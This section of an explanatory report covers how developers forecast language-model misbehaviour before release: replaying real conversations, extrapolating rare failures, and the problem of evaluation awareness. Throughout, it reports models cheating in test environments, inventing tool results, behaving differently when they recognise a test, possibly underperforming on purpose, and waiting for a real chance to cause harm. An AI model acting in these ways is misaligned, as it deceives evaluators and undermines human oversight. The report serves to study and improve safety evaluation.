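The developer of the medication assistant could avoid some of this extrapolation by testing on messages from real users. If an earlier version of the assistant is in use, its logs contain questions that nobody on the team would have thought to write, in roughly the proportions that the new version will receive them. The developer can have the new version answer these questions before release and use its failure rate as a forecast.

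Whether this helps with group D depends on who used the earlier version. If Yoruba conversations made up 5% of its use, a random sample of 20,000 logged messages would include about 1,000 from that group. If reviewers found 3% of the new version's answers to those messages unsafe, the margin of sampling error would be about ±1 percentage point, and the developer would no longer have to guess which of the tested groups D resembles. But if the earlier version had no Yoruba-speaking users, the developer would still have to extrapolate.

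### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried this approach on ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
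3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions that a grading model will use for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

Fixing the instructions in step 4 means that the developer can't redefine a category after seeing how the model behaves in use.

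The new model writes only the last reply in each conversation. The old model wrote the earlier ones, and the new model's replies might have led to a different conversation. This could matter for the long conversations in groups C and D, where a new version of the medication assistant might make an early mistake and then build on it. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

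The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use. If the medication assistant's developer made the same exclusions, it would miss every question sent with a photograph of a prescription.

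A grading model checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. They publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the methods they were comparing against, and correcting these made the simulation compare less favorably with those methods.

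### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error as 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a 1.5-fold error means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

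A strong correlation is easy to achieve here because GPT-5.4's actual rates range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that puts the common behaviours above the rare ones will correlate strongly with them. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would show each behaviour as often as GPT-5.2 had works about as well as the simulation. When calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this assumption, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

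Williams and colleagues also tested the simulation on a more useful task, predicting whether rates would rise or fall, and compared it with a set of deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses in its safety reports. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the content categories. Across the three releases, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

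Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, all on extremist content. None of the models had given an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right 9 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation was more accurate in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

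The ties also show that difficult prompts can't detect a change once every model passes them. The simulation, by contrast, detected small changes in the rate of extremist content from under 1 to a few cases per 100,000 replies. A fixed set of hard questions about medicines would have the same problem once the assistant answered all of them safely.

### Where the simulation did no better

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support the prediction (p = 0.66).

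The score was the *negative log-likelihood*, which measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is right:

loss = −(q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p))

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the actual rate. A lower score is better. The average depends mostly on the common behaviours, because a given percentage error raises it more when the behaviour is frequent. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

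| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

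The first two rows nearly cancel out, since the simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in misreported tool results but wrongly predicted that fabricated claims would fall by half. The last row makes the overall result count against the simulation. It predicted that the behaviour Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking would become much rarer, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Someone using the forecast to decide what to fix before release would have put this behaviour near the bottom of the list.

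Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it matters most, beating the assumption of unchanged rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9. But this split favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to work worse where rates changed more. The developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change. A developer who trusted the simulation only when it predicted a large change would have been right about tool results and wrong about fabricated claims and calculator hacking.

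The simulation did better in the comparison with difficult prompts. To convert scores on these prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each category to data from three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation's prediction was closer in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), down from 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) before the corrections. Because the researchers made the corrections after seeing the results, they say this comparison is not a confirmatory test. Three data points per category are also very few for fitting a curve, so the alternative was not strong.

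### Looking for new kinds of failure

A forecast for 20 known categories doesn't cover new kinds of misaligned behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also predicted that any new kind would appear in at most about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Their audit of real conversations found none above that rate.

The threshold comes from the sample size. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least 10 times. The researchers assumed that the audit finds every new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times, and that there are at most 10 such behaviours.

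The first assumption is the weaker one. The evidence for it is that the audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. The researchers call this evidence limited. Calculator hacking was the only new misalignment that they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was easier to find because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. An auditor who doesn't know that two medicines interact could read the same mistake about them 500 times without noticing it.

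### Separating the simulated environment from the inputs

A forecast can be wrong because conversations have changed since the developer sampled them, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from when GPT-5.2 was in use and one from when GPT-5.4 was.

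When GPT-5.4 replays its *own* conversations, the inputs are right, so any difference from its actual rates comes from the simulated environment, such as a web search that returns different results or software that runs the model with slightly different settings. When the researchers compare its replies across the two sets of conversations, the environment is the same, so any difference comes from the inputs. The two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

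The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed.

This is good news for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. It's weaker evidence that changes in inputs are harmless, because both sets of conversations came from the same product, a few months apart, and GPT-5.4 had no dramatically new uses. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of robustness to abrupt changes in a model's abilities or tools. If the new medication assistant can hold a conversation in Yoruba and the old one barely could, many people may start using it in Yoruba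 because of the release, and earlier conversations can't reflect that.

Recent conversations are probably the best guide to deployment rates. While a single model was in use, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions, so the variation doesn't come only from users. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that a shorter, more recent one might have been better.

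### Simulating agents that use tools

The environment is a bigger problem for agents, systems that take actions such as editing files or sending requests over a network. One session can involve hundreds of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. The developer can't restore every outside system to its past state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

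Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to network services. A third model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose wrongly in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

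A simulated session can look real and still give the wrong failure rate. For example, a simulated tool might return plausible file contents but never the odd error message that makes the agent misbehave. The researchers therefore also compared GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the simulation and in real use, and found them similar. The method seems to work for the sessions they could reconstruct, although they chose only sessions for which they had the complete code.

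OpenAI used both versions of the method before releasing GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, forecasts that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be flagged as possible harassment, before counting other safeguards in the product. For coding work, it forecasts slightly more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.4 showed, nearly all of it minor. The report describes the ChatGPT version of the method as "still experimental" and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

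### When the developer checks its own forecast

OpenAI built the models, ran the simulation, wrote the grading instructions and measured the outcomes. Public registration limits how far Williams and colleagues could adjust the forecasts afterwards, and they published results that count against their method. But the conversations are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, whereas an outside evaluator could under Chan's proposal for prediction evaluations.

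Using the same grader for both the forecast and the outcome also hides the grader's mistakes. If it detects only half the harassing replies, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but agreement between forecast and outcome is not further evidence that they are accurate.

Another weakness is that the grader can recognise several of the dishonesty categories only by reading the model's written reasoning. If a future model reasons less openly, the grader could miss the same lies before and after release. One remedy, as with other automated judges, is to have people check a sample of replies from both stages.

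Replaying real conversations produces inputs with few signs of a test, which is hard to achieve in other ways. GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as evaluations about as rarely as it did real ones.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators don't have a developer's logs, but they can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

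With WildChat, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misaligned behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though that difference could be due to chance.

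These errors are too large for a close decision. A forecast of 1% with a 2.44-fold error could mean a true rate of 0.4% or 2.4%. But even a rough forecast can be useful to outsiders, who often lack the previous model's measured rates that a developer can always fall back on. The results may also overstate how well WildChat works, because it consists of ChatGPT conversations and the researchers used it to predict ChatGPT's behaviour. It might work less well for another company's chatbot, and probably much less well for a specialised product such as the medication assistant.

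### Failures too rare to sample

Even a perfect sample of real conversations misses very rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, yet a product with 10 million conversations a day would produce it daily.

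*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how often rare failures will occur from much smaller tests. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so every input has its own probability of failure, even if the model passes when the evaluator tries it once. A thousand inputs that all passed may include some that fail once in 100 tries and others that fail once in a billion. The paper extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities rather than from pass/fail results, much as engineers use the highest river levels from a few decades to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

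The method has five steps:

1. Draw test inputs from the same population as the inputs in deployment.
2. Estimate each input's failure probability p. The evaluator can collect many answers to it and count the failures, or compute the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: ln(share of inputs with a score above ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
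5. For a deployment with n inputs, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score. Then convert the score back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The last line of the published derivation gives b the opposite sign, but the lines before it lead to the formula here.)

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight far enough into the tail. The formula then implies that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

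Suppose the developer tests 1,000 questions from group A many times each. The riskiest question gets an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time and the tenth-riskiest 0.01% of the time. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 9.2, so the factor is 0.75. (This uses two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Number of questions | Failure probability of the riskiest question |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.1% |
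| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 questions once, it would probably have seen no failures. The forecast is that among a million questions, one will get an unsafe answer about once in every 18 tries.

The fitted tail also gives the chance of at least one failure anywhere in the deployment. If the inputs have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, this chance is:

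1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if every input is fairly safe. A million inputs that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

### How accurate the tail forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, covering 19 substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used up to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two older Claude models and their base versions.

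The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

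The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or more than 3,000-fold. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were still small in absolute terms, averaging less than 0.02. But a developer planning for a billion messages needs to know whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

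In most of these experiments, a "failure" meant one specific harmful sentence, because its probability is easy to compute. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected 100 or more answers to each request and looked for a telling keyword in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%. This version is more realistic but needs far more answers. Testing 1,000 requests with 100 answers each means grading 100,000.

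They also tested a case without hostile users. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and measured how often it chose the power-seeking or self-protective option in multiple-choice questions. The highest forecast probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

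The forecast extrapolates a long way from a line fitted to only ten data points, and a different random sample could include one unusually risky input that noticeably changes the slope. The tests also covered only deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Going from 1,000 test inputs to a billion is a factor of a million, and nobody can check such a forecast without running all billion inputs.

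The method's most important condition is in its first step, where Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. They leave the effect of a shift to later work. Their method therefore extrapolates to *more* inputs of the tested kind, not to other kinds such as the Yoruba conversations. People trying to misuse a system also change their requests once they see what works, so their later requests don't come from the population the evaluators sampled.

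Logged conversations could help meet this condition because they come from real use, which makes them closer to deployment than prompts written by a language model. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past use or a small trial release. Williams and colleagues suggest that a future version of deployment simulation could sample risky conversations more often than they occur, then correct for this with the same importance weights used to adjust for a changed mix of inputs.

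### Cheaper estimates and proven bounds

Evaluators can also apply importance weights to *answers*. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe a method by Angell and colleagues that samples answers from a less safe version of a model to estimate how often the safe version fails. The less safe version gives harmful answers often, so the evaluator needs fewer samples. Each harmful answer then gets a weight:

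weight = probability of the answer from the safe version / probability of the answer from the less safe version

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and each is 10,000 times less likely to come from the safe version. The safe version's estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 5 in a million. At that rate, it would take about 200,000 answers sampled from the safe version to see one failure.

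As with inputs, the weights work only where the two distributions overlap. A less safe version of the medication assistant might recommend overdoses bluntly, while the released version fails by leaving out a warning. If the less safe version rarely leaves out warnings, the evaluator will probably see few examples of that mistake and underestimate how often the released version makes it.

Nazeri and colleagues seek a guaranteed lower bound, rather than an estimate, on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Ordinary sampling helps little when failures are rare, because a sample without failures gives a lower bound of zero. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so an evaluator can find some harmful answers by any method and add up their probabilities. Even if the search is poor, the total can't exceed the true probability, because any harmful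 answers it missed would only add to the total. A poor search does make the bound less useful.

In tests on small open models, this approach mostly gave bounds above zero where ordinary sampling with the same amount of generated text gave zero. The bounds were all below two in a million. In most of the tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a fixed list, so the proof applies only to that definition of harm.

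A lower bound on the failure probability can prove that a system is too dangerous, for example if the limit is one failure in a billion and the bound is one in a million. Proving that a system is safe requires an upper bound, because the true probability may be much higher than the lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues still get their upper bound from ordinary sampling. Their guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so a bound proven for one Yoruba question about one medicine would not apply to any other question. They leave populations of prompts to future work.

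## When the model can tell a test from real use

Most extrapolation methods assume that a system treats a test question much like a similar question from a real user. This assumption can fail for language models because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. If the model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failure rate can rise sharply between testing and real use.

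Suppose the medication assistant's test includes the question "Patient 14, aged 70, takes warfarin 5 mg daily. Is ibuprofen appropriate?" After release, a user types "my mum's 70 and on 5 mg of warfarin, can she have ibuprofen". The combination can cause serious bleeding. An embedding puts the two questions only 0.1 units apart because they are about the same medicines. However, the assistant detects from the clinical phrasing that the first question is a test, and answers it more cautiously. Its answers to the user's question are unsafe 30% of the time, although it always answers the test question safely.

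Nearest-neighbour filling estimates a 0% failure rate for the user's question. The Gaussian process from the earlier example, with a prior of 5% ± 2 points and a length scale of 1, gives 0.02% ± 0.2 points, so the true rate is about 150 standard deviations from that estimate. If the developer tested 50 more versions in the same clinical style, they would all be safe too, and the estimate would only look more certain.

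The usual checks, variograms and block hold-out, would miss the problem because they use only test questions. If the developer had real questions to compare, a classifier two-sample test could detect the different phrasing but not the difference in safety. A metric that gave enough weight to phrasing would put the two questions far apart, but the developer would have to know that phrasing was the cue.

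### One added line

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a language model from Anthropic, cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. When a line added to the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A developer who had tested the line only on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that it didn't matter.

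This result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work in a single environment, and peralice picked the line as the most telling of several changes from an earlier experiment. It also shows how the model acts when told about a test, rather than how well it recognises one unaided.

Across a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice thinks it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, an evaluator who extrapolated from the traps would overestimate Fable 5.2's honesty.

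### How often models can recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 as part of their work on simulated deployment, which replays real conversations with a new model. GPT-5.2 produced all the answers, and a separate copy of it then classified each conversation as real use or a test. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how others will oversee or grade it.

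| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
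| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Other data give less clear-cut results. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every conversation, and the questions were the ones that worked best for that model. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. GPT-5.2's classifications correspond to an AUC of about 0.97.

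The gap may be partly because the real conversations in Li and colleagues' data looked more like tests. In one experiment, six models gave real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5, where 0 means real use and 1 means a test. The 5.38% for GPT-5.2 therefore depends on which conversations the researchers used and how they asked the question.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

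A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can do both without changing its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour biases the test result. If test inputs and real inputs are otherwise alike, the bias is:

measured rate − real rate = (t − u) × (f₁ − f₀)

The model treats a share t of test inputs and a share u of real inputs as tests. Its failure rate is f₁ on inputs it treats as tests and f₀ on all others.

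Based on the detector, t = 99.99% and u = 5.38% for the scheming tests. If GPT-5.2 never failed when it believed it was in a test and failed 10% of the time otherwise, the tests would understate its real failure rate by about 9.5 percentage points. If the two failure rates were equal, there would be no bias, even though the model recognised almost every test. With simulated deployment, t falls to 5.12%, and the bias in the first example would be about 0.03 percentage points.

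These examples are illustrative, because the detector shows what the model can recognise when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while answering. Li and colleagues treat their own scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, provided the models answer honestly.

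How often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning is a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified every test for cheating as a test, but it mentioned a safety test in only 1.2% of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own language model, warns that a lack of such statements isn't evidence that the model is unaware. Measurements of a model's internal states can detect recognition that it doesn't put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on hidden states distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7.

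### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they can tell a test from real use. Researchers can check by adding statements about being in a test to a model's reasoning, or removing them, and seeing what the model does next. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Schoen and colleagues found that this changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap in compliance of more than 1% between the two settings. The earlier work it reviews was all in English, so those results may not apply to the Yoruba conversations in group D.

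Awareness of being tested may affect newer models more. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to review conversations from its automated safety audit. In 43% of them, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic's safety report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without both, nobody can correct the audit's results for it. The 43% could mean that the model hid serious misbehaviour, or that it worded some answers more cautiously.

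OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. This finding is about whether the model recognizes tests, so it doesn't show that its test results are more biased.

In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. The results would then understate what the model can do.

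### Why a safe test may always differ from a dangerous deployment

Developers can remove exam-style phrasing, but some differences are harder to remove. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* describes a problem that arises when evaluators want to know whether a model would do something catastrophic:

1. Evaluators can't give an untrusted model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so the test has to be safe.
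2. A useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to cause harm.
3. The test and the deployment therefore differ in whether the model's actions have real consequences.
4. A capable model that wants to misbehave could look for signs of this difference, and behave well until it finds them.

Suppose the medication assistant could order medicines from a pharmacy. To test whether it would ever order a lethal dose, the developer would have to use a fake pharmacy. The assistant might realise the pharmacy was fake because the order numbers never change, or because no patient ever reports receiving a delivery. Even if it could recognise only some real pharmacies, it could still kill someone by misbehaving only when it was sure the pharmacy was real.

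The argument shows that a difference exists, but not that the model can detect it. The assistant's only information about the pharmacy is the text it receives, and a good imitation could return the same text. One order is easier to imitate than months of work, during which a real pharmacy would run out of stock and patients would come back with questions. The argument also doesn't show that any particular model is disposed to misbehave.

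Measuring how well a model can tell a test from real use leads to the same problem, since developers would first have to let it act in a real deployment. *Bounding eval awareness* proposes instead that trusted experts, with help from AI tools, try to tell imitations of the tests from settings with real access to computers and the internet. If they couldn't, a model of about human-expert ability probably couldn't either. Researchers could also train a classifier on records of the experts' attempts, to cover patterns that language models can detect and people miss.

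This could give a useful limit, but it takes a lot of resources, and a model might explore its surroundings in ways a person wouldn't think of. The proposal doesn't cover models far above human ability. A commenter on the post also objects that a model that needs only one opportunity can wait for the most convincing one among a billion deployments, and that a much smaller number of tests can't establish how convincing that one will be.

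### Making tests more realistic by degrees

Evaluators can also vary how realistic a test is and see whether behaviour changes. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) uses a classifier on a model's hidden states to score how much prompts resemble real use. A language model then rewrites the prompts to raise their scores while keeping the task the same, and a second model judges whether the answers become more or less honest. The method also computes how much behaviour changes with the score.

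An evaluator could extend this trend to real use, which would have a realism score of 1. Suppose the medication assistant fails 1%, 2% and 3% of the time on versions of the test with realism scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A straight line through these results predicts a 5% failure rate in real use. That prediction holds if the failure rate keeps rising steadily with realism. But if the assistant's behaviour changes only above 0.9, when it classifies the question as almost certainly from a patient, the true rate could be 30%, with no sign of the change in the three measurements.

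Models recognize more realistic tests less often. Anthropic changed Petri, its tool for having one language model test another in invented scenarios, by rewriting the scenarios to be more plausible and using a classifier to check their realism. Both changes lowered the rate of evaluation awareness across 10 models. But a lower rate could also mean that a model's output mentions the possibility of a test less often.

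Changing the training data may not do much to reduce evaluation awareness. A talk from Apollo Research, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a small training run in which the researchers removed examples that showed evaluation awareness, but the model's awareness still rose during training.

### What replayed traffic and internal evidence can add

GPT-5.2's nearly equal rates for simulated and real conversations suggest that replay avoids most of the obvious cues. But the detector judged each conversation separately and didn't have to tell simulated ones from real ones. A model given that task might find differences.

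In a replayed conversation, the style of the earlier replies may reveal the test, because a different model wrote them. Li and colleagues found that the model behind a conversation affected how test-like it seemed, even after they had another model rewrite up to the last nine messages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal a simulation. Replay also can't give the model a real opportunity to cause harm, so a difference between safe tests and dangerous deployments remains. Replay is most useful for studying behaviour that already occurs in ordinary conversations.

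Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add labels called type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's hidden states suppressed this awareness, and the model behaved during evaluations as it would in deployment.

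The developer of the medication assistant could run the same test with and without a steering vector. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 4% with steering, the 1% figure would probably underestimate failures in real use. If the rate didn't rise, that would be only weak evidence of safety. The researchers had trained their model to have a known difference in behaviour, so they could tell when steering worked. With an ordinary model, a vector might miss the cue that matters, or change the answers for reasons unrelated to awareness.

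A model may also have more than one kind of test awareness to suppress. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, as it responded to a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its boundaries. Suppressing both kinds of awareness at once could leave the average compliance rate almost unchanged while changing many individual answers.

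### When tests make a model look worse

Models can also behave *worse* in tests. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models' behavior in a safety test, which measured whether they respect warnings they come across during a task, with their behavior in comparable cases from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

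The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they took the warning for a trick and ignored it. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, the success rate didn't change significantly, but naming the right purpose raised it substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

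*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* similarly reports that models became more honest and less deceptive when prompts looked more like real use. Li and colleagues mention that a model may also misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The developer of the medication assistant therefore can't assume that it will fail more often, or less often, in real use than it did in testing. If the assistant treats a question about the maximum dose as an exam question, it might give a full answer that reviewers mark as unsafe, even though it would have referred a real patient to a pharmacist.

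Such a test can still help to compare models. OpenAI reports that models that scored better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. Estimating a model's success rate in real use from its test score is harder. If a seventh model respected warnings in 50% of test cases, applying the gaps seen in the first six would give a success rate in real use anywhere from 60% to 87%. Even if all seven models were exchangeable, the chance that the new model's gap would fall within the range of the earlier ones is only 5 in 7, or about 71%. OpenAI also warns that environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial.

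## What regulators and developers accept as extrapolated evidence

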